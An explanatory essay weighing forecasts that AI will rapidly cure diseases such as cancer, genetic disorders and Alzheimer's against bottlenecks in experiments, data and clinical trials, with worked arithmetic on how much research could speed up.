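Emilia Javorsky, a physician, made this argument in a 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She said that "cancer" and "cure" are fuzzy terms even for experts, and that each new way of measuring tumours has revealed more complexity, including the roles of the immune system and blood supply and differences between regions of the same tumour. She contrasted cancer, which evolves along with the patient, with more static conditions such as flu and high blood pressure. High blood pressure fits that contrast, but flu doesn't, because the virus changes so much that manufacturers update the vaccine every year. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, and she thinks the promise of a cancer cure is helping to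 justify that race. She also said that survival for her father's type of cancer has barely changed in more than a decade. That may be true of his cancer, but it isn't true of myeloma or melanoma.

Combining drugs can counter this evolution, and AI could help. Suppose the patient with the invented tumour also takes a second drug that works in a different way, and one cell in a million resists it. If the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one cell in a million million resists both drugs, and a tumour of a billion cells probably contains none. Oncologists already combine drugs for this reason. Amodei expects AI to fit such treatments to the genome of each patient's cancer, which is possible today but takes a great deal of expert time. The weak point is measurement. Transformer explains that a biopsy captures only some of the tumour's cells at one moment, and that measuring a cell kills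 it. The sample may miss the few resistant cells that matter most. Amodei allows for much of this, since he calls cancer probably the hardest of these diseases to destroy completely.

### A vaccine made for one tumour

The best current example of treatment fitted to one person's cancer is intismeran, an mRNA vaccine from Moderna and Merck for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. After surgeons remove the tumour, the companies analyse a sample for mutations found only in the cancer. They then make mRNA that encodes up to 34 of them, according to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*. The patient's cells use it to produce protein fragments containing these mutations, and the immune system learns to attack any cell that displays them. Patients also receive Keytruda, a drug that stops cancer cells from hiding from immune cells. Targeting many mutations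 makes it harder for the cancer to escape, because a cell would have to lose many targets or stop displaying such fragments altogether, as some tumours do.

RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Caner Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026) reports the results of the Phase 3 trial, in which 1,137 patients at high risk of relapse took either Keytruda alone or Keytruda plus the vaccine. After a median of about two years, the vaccine had cut the risk of relapse or death by 42 percent. At two years, 82.2 percent of the vaccinated patients were alive without a relapse, versus 70 percent of the others, so the vaccine prevented a relapse or death in roughly one patient in eight. In an earlier trial of 157 patients, the reduction was 49 percent after five years. The companies expect to launch the vaccine in 2027, but the Phase 3 trial hasn't yet shown whether vaccinated patients live longer.

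Melanoma may be the easiest cancer to treat with a vaccine. Its tumours tend to carry many mutations, which gives the immune system more targets, according to Business Standard's *Moderna, Merck cancer vaccine scores big win in late-stage melanoma trial*. Trung Huynh, an analyst at the bank RBC, said the data left him less optimistic about other cancers because "melanoma was supposed to be the best case", according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*. Trials in lung, bladder and kidney cancer are under way, and Moderna expects several results within two years.

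AI had a supporting role in developing the vaccine. Machine learning is well suited to predicting which mutations in a long list are most promising, and Transformer notes that such techniques helped. But it calls the claim that AI is now discovering cancer vaccines "a huge stretch". Success can also take a long time. According to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles*, Moderna and Merck asked the FDA in 2024 whether they could seek approval on the Phase 2 results, but the agency discouraged them. Approval therefore had to wait for the Phase 3 trial.

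### Inherited disease

More than 30 million Americans have one of over 7,000 rare genetic diseases, according to HealthStat.gr's *Όταν η ιατρική κάνει θαύματα*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. Amodei expects better embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, and a safer, more reliable descendant of CRISPR to cure most of it in people already born.

The treatment of a baby known as KJ is the best evidence that gene editing can work for a single patient. He was born in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which affects about one baby in 1.3 million. He lacked a working liver enzyme needed to clear ammonia, which the body makes when it digests protein and which damages the brain. Half of babies with the disorder die in their first week. Doctors in Philadelphia contacted a gene-editing researcher on 8 August, and KJ received his first dose about six and a half months later. In the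 treatment, tiny fat particles carry instructions for an editing enzyme to the liver, where the enzyme finds the faulty spot in the DNA and changes a single letter. The FDA took only a week to clear the treatment, according to Superinteressante's *Bebê com doença incurável recebe primeira terapia pessoal de edição de genes*.

*Children's Hospital of Philadelphia Marks One-Year Anniversary* (2026) reports that a year later KJ could walk and talk, eat more protein and manage with less medicine. His doctor, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, cautioned that the treatment "isn't a cure". So even for a single-gene disease, treatment can make the illness milder without ending it. But the treatment could be developed quickly because there was no doubt about what to fix.

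KJ's treatment came out of decades of publicly funded research, and much of the remaining work is repeating it thousands of times. AI could design the editing molecules, predict where they might cut the wrong gene and prepare the paperwork. The paperwork is an obstacle because each drug still needs its own application, built from scratch, even under the "plausible mechanism" pathway that the FDA introduced in late 2025 for diseases too rare for a randomised trial. The company EveryONE Medicines shut down in March 2026, and a person familiar with the decision blamed the pathway's limits, according to BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs*. Ahrens-Nicklas's colleagues are designing "umbrella" trials that would cover several patients with different mutations.

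Price is another obstacle. The gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, which regulators first approved in 2023, costs £1,651,000 in England, Superinteressante reports. Nobody knows what KJ's treatment would have cost, because most of the companies involved worked for free. Editing can also go badly wrong. In July, McCarthy (2026) reported in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that a leading Chinese medical university was investigating the death of a young girl in a trial.

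The hardest biological problem for gene therapy is delivery to the right cells. Fat particles used for delivery naturally collect in the liver, and surgeons can inject the inner ear directly, which helps to explain why the liver and ear are among the first organs where gene therapies have worked. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* lists an FDA approval for a hearing-loss treatment. Diseases that affect cells all over the body are much harder to treat, and Amodei expects effective treatments for them to come last. His company, Anthropic, has nevertheless started with one of them. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had bought a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that waste muscles throughout the body. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* reports that the acquired company's programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects.

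Editing a patient's blood or liver cells to treat a genetic disease doesn't stop them from passing the mutation to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. Amodei's forecast that most genetic disease will disappear therefore depends on parents being willing to use embryo screening, as well as on cures.

### Alzheimer's disease

WHO estimates that 57 million people were living with dementia in 2021 and that nearly ten million develop it each year. Alzheimer's is the most common cause. Amodei predicts that prevention will come once researchers understand what causes the disease, and that it may then be fairly simple. He thinks better measuring tools are what the problem needs, and he is less hopeful about reversing existing damage.

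The estimated worldwide death rate from neurological disorders, the group that includes Alzheimer's, has not fallen as the rate for heart disease has, so there is no past decline for AI to speed up. It was about 33 per 100,000 people in both 1990 and 2021. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range for 2021 of 15 to 72, partly because doctors often record dementia inconsistently as a cause of death. The Alzheimer's drugs now on sale clear beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but they slow memory loss only modestly.

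The Alzheimer's forecast depends almost entirely on a discovery that hasn't happened, and people who know the field disagree about how much intelligence would help. Amodei sees Alzheimer's as a problem of cause and effect, because researchers have long seen the protein but can't tell what role it plays in the disease. He argues that an AI that designed better experiments might settle the question sooner. Transformer responds that nobody can trace Alzheimer's to a single molecular cause, as they can with sickle-cell disease, and that an AI can't simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Dogum, who edits a drug-discovery magazine, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, because biologists still don't understand enough.

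Prevention is also hard to study because the disease begins many years before symptoms do, so researchers must treat people who still feel well and wait to see who becomes ill. A reliable early test would shorten the wait, and developing one is probably the most useful thing AI could do here.

### Heart disease, diabetes and obesity

Amodei puts these conditions in a catch-all group. He expects most of them to be easier than cancer and Alzheimer's, and says many are already in steep decline. Heart disease fits this description best. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels, the leading cause of death, killed 235 per 100,000 people worldwide in 2021, down by a third from 358 in 1990. Much of that decline came from statins, blood-pressure pills, surgery and less smoking, without AI.

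But the decline has slowed in the United States. Deaths among men from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, fell by 4.4 percent a year between 1999 and 2011 but by less than 2 percent a year between 2012 and 2024. Fifty more years at the faster rate would cut the death rate by 90 percent, compared with 63 percent at the slower rate. Amodei doesn't say which decades he would count as normal progress, and the choice greatly affects what a "compressed" half-century means.

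Diabetes is an exception, as the worldwide death rate from diabetes and kidney disease rose by about 15 percent between 1990 and 2021. These figures end just as a new generation of obesity drugs, called GLP-1 drugs, was reaching patients. The drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar, and Amodei cites them as a simple treatment that has already made huge progress. They will probably improve the trend, and they support his view that one good discovery can change the outlook for several diseases at once. But discovering a drug isn't enough when many people can't afford it and most regain weight after stopping it. WHO counted about 890 million adults with obesity in 2022. Better drug design could produce cheaper pills with milder side effects, though getting existing treatments to patients may matter just as much.

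### Autoimmune disease

In autoimmune diseases, such as lupus, type 1 diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. The US National Institutes of Health has estimated that roughly 15 to 24 million Americans have one. The range is wide because no one counts these diseases well. Amodei mentions them only in passing.

AI-assisted drugs in this area mostly act on known targets. PsiThera, a drug company, is designing a pill that blocks TNF-alpha, an inflammatory signal that injected drugs have blocked since the late 1990s. Using its software, the company went from a first promising molecule to the stage of refining a candidate in four months, according to its announcement, which Dogum summarises. A pill would be easier for patients than injections, but it would rely on biology that researchers already understood. Another company, Montai, is testing a pill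 for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in a Phase 1 trial.

A cure for an autoimmune disease would have to stop one mistaken attack and leave the rest of the immune system alone. Drugs that dampen the whole system leave patients open to infection. The cancer drug Keytruda has the opposite problem. It removes a restraint on immune cells, which can cause inflammation in the joints, muscles and sometimes healthy organs. Researchers who learned to control the immune system precisely could use that knowledge against cancer, infections and autoimmune disease, and Koff made a similar case for studying it. Such a discovery would fit Amodei's theory of progress because it would lead to many treatments.

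### Control over one's own body

Amodei also predicts "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. He cites seventy years of advances in birth control, fertility treatment and weight management. WHO estimates that about one adult in six experiences infertility. Weight is closest to the control he describes, because of the GLP-1 drugs. Appearance has no measure like a death rate that can be tracked over time, so a prediction of full control over it can't be tested.

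Bodily traits are also connected to one another and to disease. Siegel and colleagues list height and exposure to the body's own hormones among the reasons men get more cancer than women, and they link the rise in breast cancer to women having fewer children. A drug that made people taller or changed their hormones might therefore need decades of follow-up before anyone knew all its harms. Regulators accept serious side effects in a cancer drug because the alternative is often death, but someone who takes a drug to change their looks can do without it. Editing embryos raises a different problem, because parents would make a permanent choice for a person who can't yet be asked.

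Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. According to Transformer, she wrote that she would wait longer for a cure if that let people approach powerful AI more carefully, even if it meant "losing my fertility and living under the shadow of risk".

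## The argument that experiments, data and human trials set the pace

Several of the disease forecasts depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The people who doubt Amodei's timetable mostly expect AI to help make them, but argue that thinking takes up only a small part of most projects. Researchers wait for grants, for cells to grow, for animals to age and for patients to get better or worse, and AI would have to wait too. Amodei answers that AI would shorten the waits by inventing better instruments and methods. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long those inventions would take and which waits they could remove.

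### Slow and costly experiments

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 reply to Amodei's essay, science editor Niko McCarty calls the vision inspiring but thinks that many of the obstacles are physical rather than computational. He gives the example of moving a gene from a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Nobody really knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it.

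Nearly every experiment in molecular biology needs cloning, in which researchers copy a piece of DNA, paste it into a loop and get living cells to take up the loop. Each step takes between several hours and a day, and the whole procedure can take a week. Then the cells have to grow. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, but human cells only about once a day.

Experiments also cost money, and made-to-order DNA, one of their basic ingredients, has stopped getting cheaper. Laboratories usually order it from companies, priced by the letter. The price fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but since 2020 it has been flat or even rising. The cost of reading DNA fell much faster, from $100 million for a human genome in 2001 to $700 in 2021. That is a fall of about 140,000-fold, compared with 200-fold for writing DNA.

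This matters for AI because a protein designed on a computer has to be made before anyone can test it. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which would cost about $300 at that price. If an AI proposed 10,000 such designs in an afternoon, the DNA alone would cost $3 million. Smaller proteins would be cheaper, and an AI that predicted well could send fewer designs to the laboratory, but better thinking doesn't lower the price of each test.

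Some experiments fail for reasons that aren't in any protocol. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory at the Crick Institute in London spent six months finding out why a project wasn't working. A chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket in a cell-culture well and interfering with an enzyme reaction. Rodriques concluded that a laboratory robot would have to be able to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

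An AI might have solved the gasket problem sooner by running the same reaction in several kinds of vessel at once, which would have quickly shown that one gave different results. But it would first have had to suspect the vessel, and written descriptions of experiments rarely mention gaskets. Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for research, is still optimistic. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes him predicting that AI will massively accelerate science.

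Blekhman disagrees with that prediction, at least for now, and adds many delays beyond bench work. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it comes at all. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some of the mice must grow old before they give a useful result. Universities take months more to approve animal work or agree on data sharing. Blekhman thinks AI currently improves almost none of this.

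Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced in 2026 that it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. To reach that speed, Capable also built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from rebuilding the laboratory rather than from the AI.

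The same example supports the optimists, if the company's claim is accurate. Much of the delay that Capable removed came from scheduling and paperwork, and removing it required no new discoveries about mice. An AI that was good at planning could help other laboratories do the same, if they had the money and their administrators agreed. But a 24-hour loop that can show whether a drug reaches a mouse's liver can't show whether the drug prevents dementia.

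McCarty thinks that researchers could speed up some of the biology as well. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes and could replace *E. coli* in some work. Researchers might also find ways to clone genes without living cells. He says they could solve these problems without AI, but that AI would probably help them do it faster. This puts him fairly close to Amodei on laboratory methods, which people chose and can replace.

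Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. In the online discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one of the stronger optimists asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around such obstacles. Nobody can be confident of that, but a workaround that took too long to find and check would still be too late for Amodei's timetable.

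### Data that nobody has collected

Laboratories usually measure one type of molecule in a cell at a single moment. McCarty argues that this leaves biologists with separate observations and little idea of how a cell changes over time. Even in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, biologists don't know what hundreds of the about 4,400 protein-coding genes do.

Cells also have backups, which makes it hard to work out what any one part does. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth. The rest survived and looked entirely normal, presumably because related proteins took over. Biologists couldn't have predicted either outcome from a list of parts. They would need to watch the cells adjust, and most of their tools don't let them do that.

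AlphaFold, which optimists often cite as proof that AI can get past this kind of complexity, succeeded because conditions were unusually good, according to Transformer. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a large public archive of protein structures in a standard format. DeepMind also knew what form the answer should take, and scientists already had ways to check whether a predicted shape was right. Cancer has no equivalent archive. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky says the United States doesn't even have a shared national collection of the genetic data and scans that hospitals already gather.

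Much of the older data is in poor condition. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted by Transformer, isn't sure that researchers can ever clean up and sort what they have. Other data was never collected. Abhishaike Mahajan works for Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer treatments. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he explains that companies running a trial usually measure only one or two markers in each tissue sample and may then throw the sample away. He calls human data the hardest kind to gather.

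But Mahajan describes several cases in which AI has already got more out of poor or old data. The researcher Ellen Zhong applied a deep-learning method to electron-microscope images that other scientists had analysed, and found proteins they hadn't known were there. The company Artera AI used stored samples from other companies' Phase 3 trials to build a test, now approved by the FDA, that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to hormone-blocking treatment.

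His most interesting case is Recursion, a drug company that for years photographed cells after staining them with coloured dyes. It found that its AI models did just as well with unstained images. Staining usually means killing the cells first, so dropping the dyes lets Recursion watch the same living cells for days or weeks. Better software loosened a limit on measurement, as Amodei said it would. Other researchers have loosened such limits without AI. One method, Live-seq, draws a tiny amount of fluid from a cell without killing it, so Transformer's statement that measuring a cell kills it is true of most methods but not all.

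All these successes depended on information already in the sample or image. Zhong's images also had a right answer she could check, and Mahajan thinks few questions in biology do. No analysis of a brain scan taken today can show what that brain looked like 20 years before the dementia began, so someone has to have measured it then. The UK Biobank, which Javorsky praises, has followed 500,000 people for about two decades, and researchers have used its records to predict Alzheimer's years before diagnosis. A better AI could learn more from those records but couldn't have made them accumulate faster.

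Javorsky also says that even if computer chips covered the whole Earth, they couldn't simulate one minute of a human body from the laws of physics. That may well be true, but it proves less than it seems to, because AI can learn from examples instead. AlphaFold learned about proteins this way, and virtual cells are meant to work the same way, so the real limit is whether enough good examples exist.

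### A better drug and a faster trial

Human trials are the slowest experiments. In the February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei then suggested that trials might shrink to about a year as AI got better at designing drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this exchange confused a drug's chance of success with the time its trial takes.

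A better drug is more likely to succeed in trials, but researchers still have to recruit patients, ship vials and wait for results. Recruiting 1,000 people at ten sites takes about as long for an excellent drug as for a useless one. Osteoporosis drugs, for example, pass Phase 3 about 84 percent of the time, yet their trials follow patients for three to five years. AI that improved only the success rate would get more drugs through trials without making the trials shorter.

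Amodei's argument also involves the size of a drug's effect, which is different from the chance that it works. Suppose half of untreated patients relapse within a year. If a drug cuts that to 40 percent, then by a standard calculation the trial needs about 390 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug cuts relapses to 10 percent, about 20 in each group are enough. Finding 40 patients is much quicker than finding 780, but the doctors still have to wait a year to see who relapses.

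Teslo is therefore right that being confident in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. A company that was almost certain a drug would prevent one fracture in ten would still need a huge trial to prove it. Amodei is right that a very large effect saves time. Teslo concedes in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she doesn't think this solves the problem in general. How much time a large effect saves depends on the disease. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that COVID symptoms appear within seven to ten days of exposure, while most trials in cancer or Alzheimer's need to follow people for five or six years.

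Teslo also objects to the idea that trials would become a formality if AI designed nearly perfect drugs. Large Phase 3 trials mostly confirm that a treatment works, but small early trials teach researchers how a drug behaves in the human body and how the disease responds. Today's AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, which predict human responses poorly. To design nearly perfect drugs, they would need a great deal of data from people, much of which only trials can supply, so the speed of trials would limit how fast the systems improve.

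A reader commented on the website of Asimov Press, which published the essay, that Teslo was describing today's narrow tools, not the kind of AI Amodei has in mind. The reader argued that an AI as able as the best researchers would need no more data than they do, and might also invent much faster ways of learning, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. If a drug worked in a system 100 times faster than a trial, and the result was 99 percent certain to carry over to people, the trial might take only a couple of years.

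The point about needing no more data than people do is weak, since people working from that data fail nine times in ten. The suggestion about lab-grown organs is much better, but the reader assumes the 99 percent, and someone would have to show that the organs were that reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a test is wrong no more than once in 100 drugs, researchers would need to see it judge about 300 drugs without a mistake, all with known results in people. Past trials could supply many of those results for cancer. For Alzheimer's, there are no clear successes to check the test against, because no drug has stopped the disease.

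The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) takes a similar line on regulation, recommending that models used to support a drug's approval be checked against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. That would still require human trials, but perhaps only once for each kind of test. A lab-grown organ that had proved reliable for one disease could then be used to test every later drug for it. This is the strongest version of Amodei's claim that short-run constraints loosen later, but researchers would have to validate these tests during the years his forecast covers.

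Researchers could also learn more from trials even if the trials took just as long. If companies kept their samples and measured thousands of molecules in them rather than one or two, AI would have far more data to learn from with the same number of patients. Companies could run many small trials at the same time, too. Teslo wants more of these early trials and wants them to run faster. But researchers would still have to wait when the results of one trial decide the design of the next.

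### More candidates than anyone can test

If testing is the slow part, designing more drugs may only make the queue longer. Mahajan says companies very rarely lack interesting ideas at the start, and that the trouble is the enormous cost of testing each one. Javorsky similarly says that AI-designed molecules are flooding into a system that can't supply more patients or tumour samples to match.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he expects AI to greatly increase the number of candidate drugs and warns that this will "jam or overload" the approval system unless governments reform it. He thinks AI could also relieve some of the pressure. Simulations might replace some animal tests, for example, or help to choose doses.

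The claim of a surplus can mean that there are many good candidates or just many candidates. About nine in ten drugs fail in people, so most of the drugs in the queue won't work. Even a long queue can contain nothing for a particular disease, as the family with kidney disease in Greka's project found.

Antibiotics come closer to having a surplus of good candidates. According to Javorsky, companies have found new antibiotics, some with the help of AI, that looked promising in trials but went no further. Doctors would keep a new antibiotic in reserve to stop bacteria becoming resistant to it, and patients would take it only briefly, so the company couldn't expect to earn its money back, even if more intelligence were applied to the chemistry.

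For most diseases, a shortage of testing makes it more valuable to choose well what to test. Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95 percent and would count a fall to 70 percent as success. That would mean 30 approved drugs from every 100 tested rather than five, or six times as many. His company hopes to get there by predicting which patients will respond to which drug. He has a commercial interest in the idea, but acknowledges it isn't obvious that any of this work has produced results yet.

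A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested a cheap way to check whether an AI ranks possible treatments well. The laboratory should test two or three lower-ranked treatments alongside the top choices, and repeat this over several rounds. If the top choices don't work more often, the ranking adds nothing. Laboratories that test only the top choices can't find this out, and the problem will grow as the number of candidates increases and rankings determine more of what gets tested.

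Javorsky extends the surplus argument from drugs to scientists. She says there are already more scientists than laboratory benches, and that by some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. The 73-day figure is poor evidence, because nobody can measure knowledge that precisely and such estimates usually reflect the number of papers published. Blekhman, who shares much of her scepticism, warns that AI makes papers easier to produce without making knowledge easier to gain. The shortage of benches is a better argument, and it also applies to virtual biologists.

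### Narrow tools or general AI

In *AI vs Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the essay, *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, summarises her view that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. She is enthusiastic about AI in medicine, but she credits its progress so far to single-purpose models that scientists built from carefully prepared data.

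Her examples include software that finds breast cancer in scans, predicts whether a compound will be toxic or helps a surgeon judge whether any tumour remains. For each task, many cases with known answers already existed. She contrasts this with putting all available knowledge into one enormous model and hoping that a cure for cancer comes out.

She also objects to the cost. By her figures, companies are spending more than $540 billion on the race to superintelligence in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute has $7.2 billion. But investors fund data centres because they expect to sell many services from them, and little of that money would go to cancer research if they stopped. Her complaint about neglected data collection doesn't depend on the comparison.

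Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, largely agrees with Javorsky but doesn't think narrow tools will be enough. Marcus, a longtime critic of today's language models, thinks beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology.

The case for general AI is that somebody has to make the narrow tools. A person has to notice that a question suits a model, gather and clean the data, train the model and find out where it fails. Amodei's virtual biologist would do all of that, and it could also change the methods. In the discussion of Teslo's essay, someone argued that the mathematician John von Neumann would have been no better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The optimistic reader answered that von Neumann had helped to invent the digital computer, which has since contributed to the discovery of many drugs. That is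 a good argument for the value of general intelligence, but it is discouraging about speed, because computers took decades to become much use in designing drugs.

Mahajan finds it hard to say that Amodei is clearly wrong, and he expects AI to find connections that people have missed in fields where the answers can be checked. But hundreds of thousands of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers already comb the literature, and he thinks they do it well. He doesn't expect an AI to produce whole new fields overnight.

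Even someone who expects powerful AI by 2030 has a reason to take Javorsky's advice about data. Records of how people's bodies change over ten years will exist in 2030 only if somebody began keeping them by 2020, and each year of delay in starting new records adds a year before a later AI can use them. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology companies at the firm Playground Global, told Transformer that he tends to favour those that have found a new way to create a data set where none exists.

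## How much faster: the arithmetic of bottlenecks

Optimists and sceptics both expect AI to make some steps of medical research much faster and leave others about as slow as they are now. The overall speedup depends on how much of the total time the slow steps take. If a researcher spends two months planning an experiment and one month running it, planning a thousand times faster would make the whole project only about three times faster. Several groups have made this kind of calculation, and their estimates range from a small gain to a tenfold one.

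### A three-year project in under four months

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could speed up a single research project. They divided the project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the paper. They classed eight as cognitive (mostly thinking and paperwork) and one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They then chose an acceleration factor for each type of work, defined as the time a task used to take divided by the time it takes with AI. For AI of the kind available in early 2025, they chose 2 for both types. For a future AI that does expert research with little or no supervision, they chose 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work.

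The length of the project then follows from a formula:

$$\text{total time} = \frac{\text{compressible time}}{\text{acceleration factor}} + \text{non-compressible time}$$

Non-compressible time is time spent waiting for biological processes, such as cells dividing or tumours growing. Their worked example is an invented three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, three of which are non-compressible. With the future AI, the cognitive work shrinks to about a week and the other nine laboratory months to about eleven days, but the three fixed months remain, so the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. The table gives the project's length in months for each combination of factors.

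| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast but the laboratory work doesn't speed up, the project takes about a year, a threefold gain. The tenfold gain also requires fast robots.

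The fixed three months make up 83 percent of the 3.6 months that remain, so the project's length depends much more on them than on the two speedup factors. If both factors were half as large, the project would take 4.2 months. If six months were fixed instead of three, it would take 6.5. If all twelve laboratory months were fixed, as they might be in a study of ageing mice, it would take just over a year however good the AI was.

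Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out two things that Amodei expects: simulations that replace experiments, and AI that chooses experiments well enough that researchers need fewer. Either would shorten the fixed time. Their tenfold figure is therefore an upper limit on speeding up today's kind of research, and doesn't rule out a larger gain from doing research differently.

### Where the factors come from

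The group looked for studies published in the five years to March 2025 that reported a measured speedup, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Most were either less than threefold or very large. The group used the small figures to set the speedup factor for current AI and the large ones to set the factors for future AI. Three of the five small figures for cognitive work come from consulting, professional writing and computer programming, not from science.

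The factor of 100 is based on three systems, none of which worked with living cells. One wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that writers of Wikipedia's best articles reported in its newsletter in 2008. Another did a standard analysis of gene activity in five minutes, for which two university facilities quote 10 to 12 hours. The third ran whole research projects on a computer in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, which the group counts as a speedup of 150 to 300 times. That ratio includes the human researchers' nights and weekends. Counting 40-hour weeks instead, roughly as the other two comparisons do, reduces the speedup to between 35 and 70 times.

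The evidence for the factor of 25 is more varied but not much firmer. Seven of the twelve physical figures come from three sources. One source, a self-driving laboratory for engineering proteins (robots and software that choose, run and analyse experiments in a loop), supplied three. The first describes a project that took six months, against the usual 6 to 12, and the other two are estimates by the laboratory's makers of what better planning or non-stop operation might achieve. Another source, a company that sells remote access to a robotic laboratory, supplied two. One more figure is a doctoral student's anecdote about repeating years of work in a week. Several others come from chemistry and materials science, where experiments don't have to wait for living things to grow.

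Some of the large figures also measure throughput rather than delay. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person doing two a day, partly because it handled 16 samples at a time. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn about this difference, and that researchers are likely to publish their most flattering results. The factors of 25 and 100 are best read as guesses about what might be possible, based on some striking demonstrations.

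### Eight researchers' doubts

The group also asked eight biomedical scientists to test the factors against a study each had led that was published in a leading journal. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented one, and had a similar share of cognitive work (73 percent, compared with 67 percent).

All seven who answered the question thought that a 100-fold speedup of experimental design was an overestimate. Seven of the eight said the same about coming up with hypotheses, and seven about the 25-fold speedup of experiments. They found the estimates for paperwork more believable. Four of seven thought the estimated speedup was plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for writing the manuscript. All of them rated the speed at which scientists take up new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. They disagreed widely about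 biological waiting time, which three called crucial and one insignificant. The answers presumably reflect their own projects, since one of them had needed blood from 200 people and another had to see what an intervention did after three months.

Eight researchers are too few to settle the question. They also judged only whether a factor of 100 was plausible, without giving their own estimates, so those who called it an overestimate could have had 50 or 3 in mind. But they had first read a summary of the most dramatic speedups in the literature, which if anything should have made them more inclined to accept the figure.

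Their answers also reveal a problem with the formula. Publishing the paper took these scientists nearly 14 months on average, and the group classes that as cognitive work, but most of it is waiting. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although other research suggests that reviewers spend only about six hours on a review. If AI sped up everything except publishing by the proposed factors, and a quarter of the laboratory time were fixed, the average project would shrink from 72 months to about 20. If AI sped up publishing too, the project would take about six months. Scientists can post a paper online before review, so the next project needn't always wait. Waits set by rules can be harder to avoid. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that almost a month passed between the main trial results for Pfizer's COVID vaccine and a key FDA advisory meeting, possibly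 because the FDA must announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

### What the delay does to ten years of discoveries

A published paper is still a long way from a treatment. The calculation below is the author's own, not a published forecast, and its inputs are invented.

Suppose that from year 0 discoveries come ten times as fast as before, and that each one needs *D* years to become a treatment in use. For the first *D* years, patients receive only treatments that began as older discoveries, at the old rate, which gives them *D* years' worth. In each remaining year they receive ten years' worth. After a decade the total is:

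$$D + 10 \times (10 - D)$$

With a one-year delay, 91 years' worth of treatments arrive in the decade. With a four-year delay the figure is 64, and with an eight-year delay it is 28. Each extra year of delay reduces the total by nine years' worth. With a ten-year delay, which is the recent median for human trials alone, ten years' worth arrive, the same as without AI.

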